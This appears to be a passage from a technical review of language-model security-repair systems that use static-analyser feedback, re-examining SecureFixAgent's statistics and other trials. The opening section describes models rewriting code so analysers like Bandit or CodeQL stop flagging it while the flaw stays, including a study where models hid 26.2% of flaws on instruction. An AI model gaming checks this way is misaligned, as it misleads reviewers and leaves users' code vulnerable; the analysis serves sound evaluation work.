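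Rewriting the code so that it no longer matches the rule is harder to spot. Bandit's original YAML rule, whose code is on OpenDev, flagged a call if the file imported `yaml`, the function's name ended in `.load`, and the call didn't name `SafeLoader`. This probably explains why Bandit once flagged `json.load`. The rule also misses `yaml.unsafe_load(stream)`, which is just as dangerous as the call in the original `read_settings`, so a model that switched to it would clear the alert and keep the flaw. Semgrep's rule for the same flaw does cover `unsafe_load`, and the sample rule in Bandit's manual reports any call with `unsafe_load` in its name. A project could therefore catch this rewrite with a few lines of code, but somebody has to think of each rewrite before a rule can cover it.

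CodeQL is harder to evade because it follows data through the program, so passing a value through an extra variable doesn't hide a flaw. But it relies on handwritten descriptions of how data passes through library functions, and some of these are incomplete. In the main part of their experiment, Cao and colleagues showed a model each alert and told it to rewrite one function while keeping the flaw. With three attempts per flaw, the model hid 45 of the 172 flaws from CodeQL (26.2%). The successful rewrites changed a median of three lines, and most used library functions for which CodeQL had partial descriptions.

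This model was instructed to preserve the flaw, so the 26.2% does not estimate how often ordinary repair hides one. But the edits were small and looked like routine maintenance. Cao and colleagues argue that a model or developer who keeps trying changes until the alert clears could make such an edit by accident. Nobody has yet measured how often that happens.

Adding more analysers would help only partly. ODGen, which other researchers built independently of CodeQL, missed 32 of the 43 successful rewrites that Cao and colleagues could test it on. Of the 30 that they could test on CodeQL, ODGen and njsscan, a simpler pattern-matching tool, 16 were missed by all three.

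Lunghi and colleagues show how far clean scans can overstate security. They tried four ways of giving analyser feedback to three models on the tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and that a separate language model judged secure rose significantly in only two. Hidden flaws may explain part of the gap. Another reason is that the judge model rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure before any feedback, so clearing their alerts couldn't raise the share judged secure.

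## Did checked repair beat unchecked repair in the direct comparison?

Gajjar and colleagues found that SecureFixAgent's loop fixed more flaws than single-pass repair and had fewer false positives. However, their percentages appear to come from only 74 programs. On those programs, the loop avoided one false positive with the original model and three with a version trained for the task.

### The experiment

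The team used Python code from four sources. They generated 740 programs themselves and inserted 52 types of flaw at random places, so they knew where each flaw was. They took another 1,258 samples from PySecDB, a collection of security-related code changes. A further 130 came from SecurityEval, which tests whether models write secure code, and 40 came from CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications. These add up to 2,168 samples, but Gajjar's page about the project, *SecureFixAgent.app*, gives the total as "2350+".

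The direct comparison used six open models with at most 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own computers: DeepSeek Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes each, CodeLlama and CodeGemma. All six are much weaker than the best agents on PatchBench, so a checking loop might help a current model more or less than it helped these.

The researchers tested each model as released and again after training it further on flawed programs and their fixes. This fine-tuning used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of weights added to the model.

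There were three configurations: Bandit alone with no repair, single-pass repair, and the full SecureFixAgent loop.

| Configuration | Fix accuracy | False positives | Average rounds | Clarity of explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit alone | 0% | 18.91% | – | – |
| Single pass, untuned model | 74.32% | 13.57% | 1 | 2.7 |
| Single pass, tuned model | 79.72% | 12.16% | 1 | 4.2 |
| Loop, untuned model | 81.08% | 12.16% | 4 | 4.3 |
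| Loop, tuned model | 87.83% | 8.11% | 3 | 4.5 |

The last column is the average rating from 15 computer science graduates, early-career employees and consultants. They rated the model's explanations, not its patches.

The two loop results seem to come from one model, the larger Qwen2.5-Coder, because the single-pass percentages match that model's in a separate table of single-pass results for all six models. Gajjar and colleagues say the loop did better across all the models, but they give no loop results for the other five.

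### Separating the loop from the fine-tuning

According to the paper's abstract, SecureFixAgent improved fix accuracy by 13.51 points and reduced false positives by 5.46 points compared with pre-trained models. Both figures come from comparing the loop using a tuned model with a single pass using an untuned one, so they combine the effects of the loop and the training.

The differences are smaller when the same model is compared with and without the loop. With the untuned model, the loop raised fix accuracy from 74.32% to 81.08% and lowered false positives from 13.57% to 12.16%. With the tuned model, fix accuracy rose from 79.72% to 87.83% and false positives fell from 12.16% to 8.11%. The paper's discussion correctly gives the loop's gain in fix accuracy as 7 to 8 points, but it repeats the larger figure for false positives.

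The abstract also reports that false positives fell by 10.8 points compared with Bandit alone. A tuned model working in a single pass accounts for 6.75 of those points, so more than half of this improvement didn't need a re-scan either.

Fine-tuning alone did about as well as the loop alone. The tuned model in a single pass had the same false-positive rate as the untuned model in the loop, and its fix accuracy was only 1.36 points lower. The loop took four rounds on average. Training takes extra work too, but a team does it once and not for every repair.

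The evidence for fine-tuning is also broader, because the researchers report its effect on all six models. Each model fixed more flaws after training. Five had fewer false positives, and CodeLlama's rate stayed the same.

### Why the test set probably held 74 programs

Gajjar and colleagues do not give the size of their test set, but it was probably 74. Their fix accuracy of 74.32% is 55 out of 74, and no smaller total produces that percentage. Almost every other figure for fixes and false positives, including those for the other five models, is also a multiple of 1/74. The one exception is 13.57%, which is probably a slip for 13.51%, or 10 out of 74. The headline fall of 5.46 points would then be 5.41.

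A test set of 74 would also be exactly a tenth of the 740 synthetic programs, and researchers often hold back a tenth of their data for testing. If the test set was drawn this way, the main results cover only artificial flaws, although the paper says they also cover real-world data. Both the size and the origin of the test set are inferences. A larger multiple of 74 would also fit the percentages, but it is very unlikely that every count would then reduce to a whole number out of 74.

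With 74 programs, the results come to these counts:

| Comparison | Fixes | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the loop to the untuned model | 55 → 60 | 10 → 9 |
| Adding the loop to the tuned model | 59 → 65 | 9 → 6 |
| Adding both the loop and the tuning | 55 → 65 | 10 → 6 |

The loop fixed surprisingly few of the programs that a single pass had failed to repair. The untuned model failed on 19 programs in a single pass. If each further round had given it an independent 74% chance of success, four rounds would have fixed more than 99% of the programs, but the loop reached only 81%. The model must therefore have repeated most of its failures even when given Bandit's report. The tuned model did somewhat better, with a net gain of six programs from 15 failures.

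### Could the difference be chance?

Gajjar and colleagues planned to check statistical significance with paired t-tests, but they report no p-values. An exact McNemar test gives a rough idea of what they could have found. It applies when two methods run on the same programs, and it uses only the programs on which the methods had different outcomes. If the loop made no difference, each of those programs would be equally likely to favour either method, like a coin toss. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the two-sided p-value, which can be written as

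```
p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,k)] / 2^n
```

Here n is the number of programs whose outcomes differed between the two methods, k is the number of those that favoured the method that did worse, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i programs from n. If the methods tie, p is 1.

The paper gives totals but not the outcome for each program, so n and k are unknown. In the best case for the loop, every difference was in its favour. For the three false positives it avoided with the tuned model, n would then be 3 and k would be 0, so p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

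The next table shows the best case for the loop and a slightly worse one. In the worse case, unchecked repair succeeded on one program where the loop failed, so the loop needed one extra success elsewhere to reach the same total.

| Effect of adding the loop | p in the best case | p if one program went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fewer false positive, untuned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 fewer false positives, tuned | 0.25 | 0.38 |
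| 5 more fixes, untuned | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 6 more fixes, tuned | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The gain in fixes may well be real. The exact test is also conservative, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend a less strict version called mid-p. In the best case, mid-p gives p-values of 0.03 for the five extra fixes and 0.02 for the six. It gives 0.13 for the drop of three false positives, which still isn't significant. Even with the loop and the tuning together, the drop of four false positives has a best-case p of 0.06 under mid-p and 0.13 under the exact test.

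This doesn't mean that the loop had no effect on false positives, because 74 programs are too few to tell. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for the number needed in each of two separate groups:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall from 12% to 8%, which is about what the tuned model showed, p₁ is 0.12 and p₂ is 0.08:

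```
n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0736) / 0.0016 ≈ 880
```

A trial would need about 880 programs in each group to detect the fall reliably, 12 times the 74 that Gajjar and colleagues seem to have used. Running both methods on the same programs reduces the number needed. If every difference favoured the loop, the exact test would need about 200 programs. With 74, it would detect the fall only about 8% of the time.

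These calculations treat each program's outcome as fixed, but a model can write a different patch each time it runs. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, warns that a model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The SecureFixAgent results have no error bars or figures for repeated runs. Repeating runs can help a lot when there are few tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right. Two models must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant, but averaging over repeated answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

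### What counted as a false positive

The paper never defines a false positive for a repair. In the Bandit-only configuration, the term must mean false alarms, since Bandit writes no patches. In the other configurations it could mean several things, some of which would change what the fall in false positives implies.

The false-positive column seems to count needless repairs. On that reading, Bandit raised 14 false alarms and the tuned loop patched only six of them. But in a single pass, the smallest untuned model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, had a false-positive rate of 21.62%, or 16 out of 74. A model that only judged Bandit's alerts couldn't needlessly repair 16 of them if only 14 were false, so the models in the single-pass trials may have looked for flaws without Bandit's report. If so, the loop had an advantage from Bandit's first scan, before any re-scan.

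It is also unclear what the 74 items were. If they were alerts and 14 were false, only 60 real flaws would be left to fix, but the tuned loop received credit for 65 fixes. The items may instead have been programs that each contained a real flaw, with some programs also triggering a false alarm.

Another possibility is that the column counts false alarms that remain after the repair, in which case a model could improve its score by making needless repairs. For example, Bandit once wrongly flagged the safe call `yaml.load(stream, yaml.SafeLoader)`. A model that rewrote such a call would end up with fewer false alarms than one that correctly left it alone. A fall in false positives could then mean more unnecessary edits, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

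### What else the comparison leaves open

Gajjar and colleagues conclude that the loop reduces unnecessary edits, but they report no measure of edit size, such as changed lines or tokens, and do not compare the patches with minimal repairs. Their only specific observation about unnecessary edits is that CodeLlama and CodeGemma sometimes made extra formatting changes. They could have measured edit size on the synthetic programs, where undoing the injected flaw gives a minimal repair, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' study. The prompts also asked for minimal changes, so even if the edits were small, the loop might not have been the reason.

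The trial also can't show which part of the loop helped. If the drop in false positives reflects fewer needless repairs, the most likely cause is the step in which the model judges whether each alert is real, which doesn't depend on the re-scan. The researchers could have tested this by adding a configuration in which the model received Bandit's report, dismissed the alerts it thought false, patched the rest once and stopped. If that version had also produced six false positives, the re-scan would have contributed nothing to the reduction. The paper reports fix success for each round, but not false positives.

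The study probably also used Bandit to measure success. The algorithm ends with a Bandit scan to confirm the fixes, and Gajjar's project page also lists a final Bandit run for this purpose. The paper doesn't mention functional tests, exploits or human review of the patches. The researchers knew where they had injected the synthetic flaws, so they could have checked those places independently, but they don't describe doing so.

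If the experiment used Bandit to decide whether a program was fixed, the comparison favoured the loop. A single-pass model had one attempt to clear Bandit's alerts, whereas the loop showed its model the alerts and let it try again. Fix accuracy would then mean the share of programs in which the alert had gone, even if the model had only suppressed it without fixing the flaw. The experiment might still show that the loop clears more alerts, but it would not show that the loop repairs more flaws.

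### A second system from the same group

In April 2026, Gajjar followed SecureFixAgent with *Verify Before You Fix*, which addresses some of these problems. The new system tries to exploit each suspected flaw before repairing it, and covers Java, Python and C++. The dataset is much larger, at 120,000 files, with 12,000 used for testing. Half the files in the dataset are vulnerable, and about a fifth are synthetic.

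The system works in three stages:

1. **Detection.** A trained classifier combines the structure of the code with a language model's representation of its text, and labels each file vulnerable or safe. It is right about 90% of the time.
2. **Validation.** A small language model proposes an attack on each flagged file. An agent runs the attack in an isolated container, usually with three to five different inputs, and watches what the program does. It needs at least one piece of confirming evidence to approve a repair.
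3. **Repair.** A fine-tuned model receives the code, the successful attack and its observed effect, and writes a small patch. The classifier then examines the patched code. If it still flags the file, the model tries again, up to five times.

For Python, the agent replaces functions such as `os.system` with versions that record each call. If it tested `read_settings`, it could supply a YAML file that names `os.system` and check whether the loader called it. `SafeLoader` would not call it, so the system would not approve a repair. But the paper reports that validation sometimes misses real flaws in complex deserialisation, which means turning stored data back into program objects. The YAML flaw is of this type.

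On average, the agent confirmed 69.5% of flagged files as exploitable and rejected 60.5% of the classifier's false alarms. It also briefly checked files the classifier had passed and found 14% of the flaws the classifier had missed. The repair stage succeeded in 83.8% of cases, after an average of 2.8 rounds, and 11.1% of cases failed after all five rounds. Validation took about two-thirds of the running time.

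### What happened without validation

The most relevant result comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. The full system resolved 69.74% of flaws. Without validation, that share fell by 9.56 percentage points, and the number of unnecessary repairs rose by 131.7%.

Removing validation increased unnecessary repairs by 131.7%, to 2.3 times as many, so validation prevented about 57% of them. That is close to the 60.5% of false alarms that the agent rejected. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the system avoided 73.13% of unnecessary repairs. If that were the effect of validation alone, removing it would have multiplied them by 3.7. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but even 57% would be a substantial reduction. A classifier that is about 90% accurate should produce roughly 600 false alarms on 6,000 safe test files, so chance is a much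 smaller concern here than in the SecureFixAgent trial.

The figures for resolved flaws are harder to interpret. If the system confirms 69.5% of flagged files and repairs 83.8% of those, it should resolve about 58% of all flagged files, and fewer if some confirmed files were actually safe. The reported 69.74% must therefore use a different total, which the paper does not specify. Success also fell without validation, which is odd because more of the real flaws should then have reached the repair stage. One possible reason is that the ablation removed both the filter and the working attack that had guided the repair model's patches.

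The repair model may also have trained on fixes for the test files. It trained on 60,000 pairs of flawed and fixed code, which is the number of vulnerable files in the entire dataset, but the training portion should contain only about 48,000. Unless the extra pairs came from elsewhere, the 83.8% would overstate how well the model repairs new flaws. Such an overlap wouldn't affect the number of false alarms that validation rejected, because a separate agent handled that stage.

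### Which gaps it fills

*Verify Before You Fix* measures false positives much more clearly. It reports false alarms from detection separately from the unnecessary repairs that follow, and its ablation isolates the step that decides what to repair. However, that step runs attacks, whereas SecureFixAgent's model only read the alert and the code. The result supports checking an alert before repair but does not show whether a model can check it reliably by reading alone.

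*Verify Before You Fix* has no trial in which the repair model wrote one patch and stopped, so it can't show what checking a patch afterwards contributes. The paper criticises SecureFixAgent and two other systems for relying on static analysis for validation, but its own check has the same weakness, because the classifier that flagged a file also decides whether the patch worked, without running the program. The system already has a successful attack for each flaw it repairs, but the paper does not describe rerunning that attack on the patched code.

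The paper also doesn't report how many lines the patches changed. The system is supposed to compare each successful patch with the original and confirm that only the regions involved in the flaw have changed, but the paper doesn't report how many patches failed this comparison. The comparison checks only where an edit is, so it could let through surplus code next to the repair, as could SecureFixAgent's patching of one segment at a time.

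## What do other trials of analyser feedback show?

SecureFixAgent's comparison probably covered only 74 programs, but other researchers have run larger trials in which a model receives an analyser's reports and revises its code. The number of alerts fell in nearly all of these trials, often by two-thirds or more. Fewer trials tested whether the code still worked, and none counted unnecessary edits.

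Most of these trials also differ in that a model repairs a short new program that it or another model wrote, so there is no existing project to disturb.

### Bandit's reports as feedback

Alrashedy and colleagues ran one of the earliest trials, in 2023. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama to write Python functions for 470 tasks from Stack Overflow and for two smaller sets of tasks. They then compared several ways of getting each model to repair its own code:

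- **Direct prompting.** The researchers asked the model whether the function had a security issue and told it to fix any it found.
- **Bandit feedback.** They gave the model Bandit's report on the function.
- **FDSP** (feedback-driven security patching). This was the researchers' full loop, with several possible solutions and several rounds for each.

The trial measured the share of programs that Bandit still flagged and, as a second check, the share that CodeQL flagged. The table gives GPT-4's results on the 470 tasks.

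| Method | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Direct prompting | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Bandit feedback | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

FDSP, which uses Bandit's feedback to repair code, did far better than direct prompting when Bandit checked the results. The two methods differed by half a percentage point, or about two programs, when the results were checked with CodeQL, which took no part in the repair. Direct prompting reduced CodeQL alerts by about four-fifths as much as FDSP did, without using an analyser. On each of the two smaller sets, CodeQL flagged about ten of GPT-4's programs after FDSP and seven after direct prompting. GPT-3.5 gained more from the feedback. On the 470 tasks, CodeQL flagged 5.7% of its programs after FDSP and 8.5% after direct prompting.

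Alrashedy and colleagues did not test whether the repaired functions worked, and they acknowledge that the changes could break a program. They came closest to examining unnecessary edits when they read the solutions GPT-4 proposed for 30 vulnerable programs. About a quarter of the solutions included a general precaution such as input validation or error handling, the kind of addition that Zhu and colleagues often found in over-edited code. Alrashedy and colleagues did not record how many of these precautions ended up in the programs, or whether any were needed.

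Lunghi and colleagues retested FDSP in 2026 with newer models and a limit of five rounds. They checked function and security separately from the analyser that gave the feedback. They also included Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser. The next table shows the share of programs that both worked and were secure for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models they tried.

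| Method | RiskyPy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 31.2% | 37.7% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 66.2% | 31.2% | 2.4% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 61.6% | 30.2% | 24.6% |

RiskyPy contains tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions to them. FDSP with Bandit gained 13.7 points there, but Self-Refine gained 11.0 without using any analyser alerts. The analysers have no rule for most of the flaws in SecEvalPlus, so feedback made almost no difference. The web servers in BaxBench have to accept outside connections, and FDSP broke nearly all of them by changing the address they listened on.

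The other two models were from the Qwen2.5 family. FDSP did not significantly improve either of them on any of the three sets, and Self-Refine didn't help them either. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Self-Refine also used 18 times as many tokens as writing the program once, compared with about ten times for FDSP. Asking a model to review its own work is therefore not a reliable substitute for an analyser. But if a trial doesn't include self-review for comparison, it is easy to credit the analyser with improvements that the model would have made anyway.

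The type of alert matters too. Lunghi and colleagues tracked individual alerts in one of their methods, which interrupts the model as it writes and shows it the alert. One Semgrep rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Removing it usually requires some restructuring of the program. DeepSeek produced a working, secure program in 21 of 33 such cases and broke none. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23. Another rule requires only replacing the standard XML parser with a safer one. On that rule, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 of 99 cases and broke 6.

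### How much do further rounds add?

Gong and colleagues tested repeated scanning in 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote code for 67 Python tasks, CodeQL and Bandit scanned it, and one of the two models tried to repair the flagged programs, for up to five rounds. The researchers tested all four pairings of writer and repairer, five times each. On average, the analysers flagged about 45 programs at the start and 10 at the end. The share of flagged programs repaired ranged from 65.9%, when GPT-3.5 repaired its own code, to 85.5%, when GPT-4 did.

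Gong and colleagues compare these figures with the success rates for a single attempt, which averaged 33.2% for GPT-3.5 and 59.6% for GPT-4. This comparison overstates the benefit of the loop, because the two experiments used different tasks and probably different standards. The single attempts covered all 121 tasks in the benchmark, and a repair counted only if CodeQL, Bandit and human reviewers all found the code free of the flaw. The loop covered only the 67 tasks that CodeQL had suitable queries for. Its success rates seem to come mainly from the two analysers, although the researchers also reviewed the final code by hand. Within the loop, progress slowed considerably after the second round.

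Alrashedy and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the same 470 tasks by limiting FDSP to one round per solution. Bandit flagged 9.5% of GPT-4's programs with one round and 7.4% with several, a difference of about ten programs. CodeQL, which was outside the feedback loop, flagged 7.9% with one round and 7.7% with several, a difference of one program.

Cheng found a much larger benefit from a second attempt in a trial that used tests instead of a static analyser. GPT-5 and GLM-5 each tried to fix 26 flaws in three web applications, starting each fix from a failing security test. After one attempt, each model had fixed 8 of the 26 without breaking a functional test. When the models could retry after a failed patch, GPT-5 fixed 17 and GLM-5 fixed 20.

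The test results may not explain all of this gain. Before the second attempt, Cheng also supplied any files missing from the prompt that the model's first answer had asked for or referred to. These files probably helped, because across both models, 32 of the 36 first patches that failed to fix the flaw had edited the wrong part of the code.

Those 32 patches changed code without fixing anything. Any that stayed in the file would have become unnecessary code alongside the eventual fix, but Cheng did not count these leftover edits.

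### An alert cleared by breaking the program

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) combined analyser reports with functional tests and allowed up to ten rounds. GPT-4o wrote programs for the same 470 tasks that Alrashedy and colleagues had used. Bandit checked the programs for security flaws, and Pylint, a more general analyser for Python, checked style and likely errors. The researchers ran the trial five times, changing how many reported issues the model saw in each round: one, two, three, five or all of them.

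Bandit flagged 43% to 45% of the programs at the start and 13% to 15% at the end, depending on the version. The share that passed the tests rose from 36–38% to 47–48%. Many programs stopped improving by the third or fourth round.

The increase in working programs doesn't show that analyser feedback makes code work better, because the model also received details of the error whenever a program failed a test. The trial had no version without those details.

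The loop kept a new version of a program only if it scored at least as well as the old one:

```
score = −(total weight of the reported issues)   if all tests pass
score = −∞                                       if any test fails
```

A security alert is weighted 10, 20 or 30 depending on its severity, and every Pylint issue is weighted 3. A version that fixes four style issues and adds one minor security alert therefore scores two points better than the version before it. Blyth and colleagues found that 5% of rounds introduced new security alerts, but they do not report how many of those alerts the loop accepted.

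The test condition also protected less than it seems to, because when both versions failed the tests, the loop kept the one with the lower total weight, even if it was more badly broken. More than 60% of the programs failed at the start, so this rule must have applied often.

One of the paper's own examples shows what can go wrong. The task was to count the rows in a database table. GPT-4o's first version put the table's name straight into the query, and Bandit warned of possible SQL injection, in which an outsider alters a query by supplying a crafted value. The relevant lines changed as follows:

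```python
# Before
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute(query)

# After
query = "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?"
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder that the database fills in safely, which is the standard repair for SQL injection. But SQLite, the database in this example, accepts placeholders only for values, not table names. The new query is always a syntax error, so the function prints an error message and never returns a count. Blyth and colleagues nevertheless present the issue as resolved. In Alrashedy and colleagues' example of the same problem, one of the possible solutions GPT-4 listed was to check the name against a list of approved tables, which would have worked.

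The patch is a hallucinated edit, because it relies on a feature that SQLite doesn't have. Bandit wouldn't flag it, since the query is now a fixed string. The patch also contains surplus code. It adds type annotations that neither analyser had flagged as missing, and it leaves the variable `query` unused. The prompt may have encouraged such changes, because it allowed the model to edit any part of the code.

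### What happened to false alarms

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, deliberately left false alarms in the feedback because an automated system would have nobody to remove them. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which date from around 2024 or slightly earlier. The study appeared in a journal in March 2026, but a preprint of the same title dates from 2024.

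The four models wrote C programs for simple tasks, and the researchers kept the 89 tasks for which every model's code compiled. Infer, Meta's static analyser, raised 44 alerts on these programs. The researchers checked each one by hand and judged five false. Every model then tried to clear all 44 alerts, including those on the other models' programs, in up to six rounds. That made 176 cases:

| Result after repair | Cases |
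|---|---|
| Alert gone | 131 |
| Alert still there | 39 |
| Missing from the final count because code no longer compiled | 6 |

Llama 3 70B and Mixtral each cleared 39 of the 44 alerts, while Gemma cleared 24. Infer also raised three new alerts on the repaired code, all of them false.

The researchers inspected the 39 remaining alerts and judged 38 of them false. This is odd, because only 20 of the original cases were false alarms (five alerts for each of four models), and the models had cleared some of those. At least 18 of the 38 must therefore have started as real flaws.

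The models most likely fixed these flaws in ways that Infer didn't recognise, so alerts that had been true became false. If so, the re-scan wrongly rejected at least 18 correct repairs. The researchers may also have judged similar alerts differently in their two inspections. Either way, the re-scan was a poor guide to what was left to fix, since Infer reported 39 flaws and the researchers found one.

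Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that the models seemed able to ignore false alarms, but they also report that the models "fixed" some of them, making needless repairs. They don't say how many of these repairs there were or what the models changed. For this part of the study, they report only Infer's alerts, not whether the repaired programs still passed their tests.

In Gong and colleagues' study, human reviewers judged that Bandit had wrongly flagged only 4 of 484 programs, and CodeQL none. The tasks were designed to provoke particular flaws, and about three-quarters of the programs contained the expected one. A feedback loop has far fewer chances to make unnecessary repairs on such code than on RiskyPy, where about half of the flagged working programs were already secure.

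Cheng's trial couldn't measure how spurious findings affect repairs, because every repair started from a security test that really did fail. In a separate part of the study, the models listed likely risks from a description of each application. They named eight to ten of the ten categories in a standard list of web risks, although the failing tests covered only seven. Some of the extra findings may have been spurious, but Cheng did not ask the models to repair them.

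### CORE's ranking step

CORE, a system that Microsoft researchers built in 2023, is the only one of these systems with a separate step for catching unwanted changes. It uses two models, and *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023) describes how they work together:

1. The "proposer" model receives the analyser's warning and the tool provider's recommended remedy, and writes several possible revisions.
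2. The system re-scans the revisions and keeps those that pass.
3. The "ranker" model scores the remaining revisions using criteria close to those a developer would apply.
4. The developer sees the revisions in order of their scores.

CORE includes a ranker because its proposer can change what a program does in subtle ways that the analyser doesn't detect. On Java code, CORE produced revisions that passed the analyser for 76.8% of files across ten quality checks, compared with 78.3% for a specialised repair tool. Both figures measure cleared alerts, so they don't show whether the ranking helped.

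Blyth and colleagues summarise a second experiment, on 765 Python files and 52 CodeQL queries, in which GPT-3.5 proposed revisions and GPT-4 ranked them. They report that CORE succeeded on 59.2% of the files and that the ranking reduced false positives by 25.8%. They don't define a false positive, but GPT-4 only ranked revisions that had already passed the re-scan, so they presumably mean a revision that a human reviewer would still reject.

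If the 25.8% is a relative reduction, about three-quarters of the bad revisions remained. The figure also doesn't distinguish correct fixes with surplus code from wrong fixes. The result is still some evidence that a system can reduce unwanted changes after a re-scan, although the improvement comes from a second model's judgement, not the re-scan.

### What each trial measured

| Trial | Source of feedback | Most rounds | Effect on alerts | Effect on working code |
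|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alrashedy and colleagues, GPT-4 | Bandit | Several | Flagged programs fell from 40.2% to 7.4% | Not tested |
| *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, Java | Analyser's warnings and recommended remedies | Not comparable | 76.8% of files passed | No test result given |
| Gong and colleagues | CodeQL and Bandit | 5 | 66% to 86% of flagged programs repaired | Not tested |
| Blyth and colleagues | Bandit, Pylint and tests | 10 | Flagged programs fell from about 44% to 14% | Share passing tests rose by about 10 points |
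| Dolcetti and colleagues | Infer | 6 | 131 of 176 cleared | Not reported for these repairs |
| Cheng | Tests | 2 | No analyser | Fixes without a regression rose from 8 to 17 or 20 out of 26 |
| Lunghi and colleagues, FDSP with DeepSeek on RiskyPy | Bandit | 5 | Flagged programs fell from 90.0% to 24.7% | Working programs fell from 96.3% to 77.6% |

Although the trials used different analysers, languages and models, their results on alerts were similar, with most of the loops clearing between about 60% and 90% of the alerts first reported. The effect on working code was much less consistent. The share of working programs rose in Blyth and colleagues' trial, where the model also saw test errors, and fell in Lunghi and colleagues' trial, where it saw only Bandit's reports.

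None of the trials measured how much code the models changed beyond what the repair needed. In most of them, this would have seemed unimportant, because a model had just written the program being repaired. Nobody had to review the changes, and no other code depended on the first version. Some prompts also asked for a complete new program. Gong and colleagues told the model to generate "the complete fixed code", which does little to discourage unnecessary changes. Even if the trials had counted such changes, the results might not apply to a model that patches an established project.

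Some of the missing measurements could still be made with little effort, because Gong et al., Dolcetti et al. and Lunghi et al. have all published data from their experiments. Where the files include the programs from before and after a repair, anyone could calculate how much the model changed. Measuring how much of that change was unnecessary would also require a minimal repair for each program, but some alerts have a standard one. For Semgrep's XML rule, for example, a reasonable minimal repair would replace only the parser.

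## What else reduces unnecessary edits?

Re-scanning a patch happens after the model has edited the code. Other methods act earlier, on the list of alerts or on how the model writes its patch. Some repair systems run the patched program as well as scanning it.

### Screening out false alarms before the repair

Screening out false alarms before they reach the repair model prevents needless repairs in response to them. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can do this screening in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*. A model classified each alert as a real flaw or a false alarm. The researchers ran it several times on the same alert and checked whether its verdicts agreed, which they call a consistency check. On one of their three test sets, they also had the model compare the reasoning from each run before choosing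 a verdict.

Recall here is the share of real flaws that the system keeps for repair or human attention, and specificity is the share of false alarms that it dismisses. Three mid-tier reasoning models (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) reached at least 98% recall and 94.8% specificity on every test set.

In the invented run of 100 alerts, 60 were real and 40 were false, and the model made 24 needless repairs. Screening at these rates would dismiss about 38 of the 40 false alarms and lose about one real flaw, so the model could make at most about two needless repairs. Screening helps less when real flaws are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 alerts were real, about 51 false alarms would still reach the repair model along with nearly all the real flaws, so most of the alerts it received would be false.

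A consistency check works because some of a model's mistakes are random. Suppose a model wrongly dismisses a real flaw 10% of the time, and the system dismisses an alert only if the model judges it false in all three runs. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of missing the flaw would fall to 0.1%. But the rule also makes false alarms harder to dismiss. A model that recognises a false alarm 95% of the time would do so in all three runs only 86% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time.

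One of the test sets, Juliet, is a public collection of artificial programs, and o4-mini could often identify the test case even after the researchers removed revealing details. Klieber and colleagues therefore base their general claims mainly on FormAI, a set of AI-generated C programs, which they scored against their own unpublished labels.

Results on harder data vary more between models. *ZeroFalse* (2025) scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on one benchmark. On a more realistic one, it scored only 0.372, while GPT-5 scored 0.955. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, combining language models with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of false alarms while keeping recall high.

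The main danger is that screening also discards real flaws, a risk that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes for general-purpose coding agents. CodeCureAgent's hand-checked decisions give a specificity of 94%, about the same as in Klieber and colleagues' study, but a recall of only 91%. In security work, a missed flaw usually does more harm than a needless repair.

One way to reduce this danger is to let the model prepare the evidence but not make the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that does this for warnings about Android device drivers. The model writes a small C program that sets up the code around the warning, and a separate program analysis then determines whether the reported error can occur there. EVIDENT dismissed 111 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. When the model made the final decision instead,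 it dismissed some real bugs.

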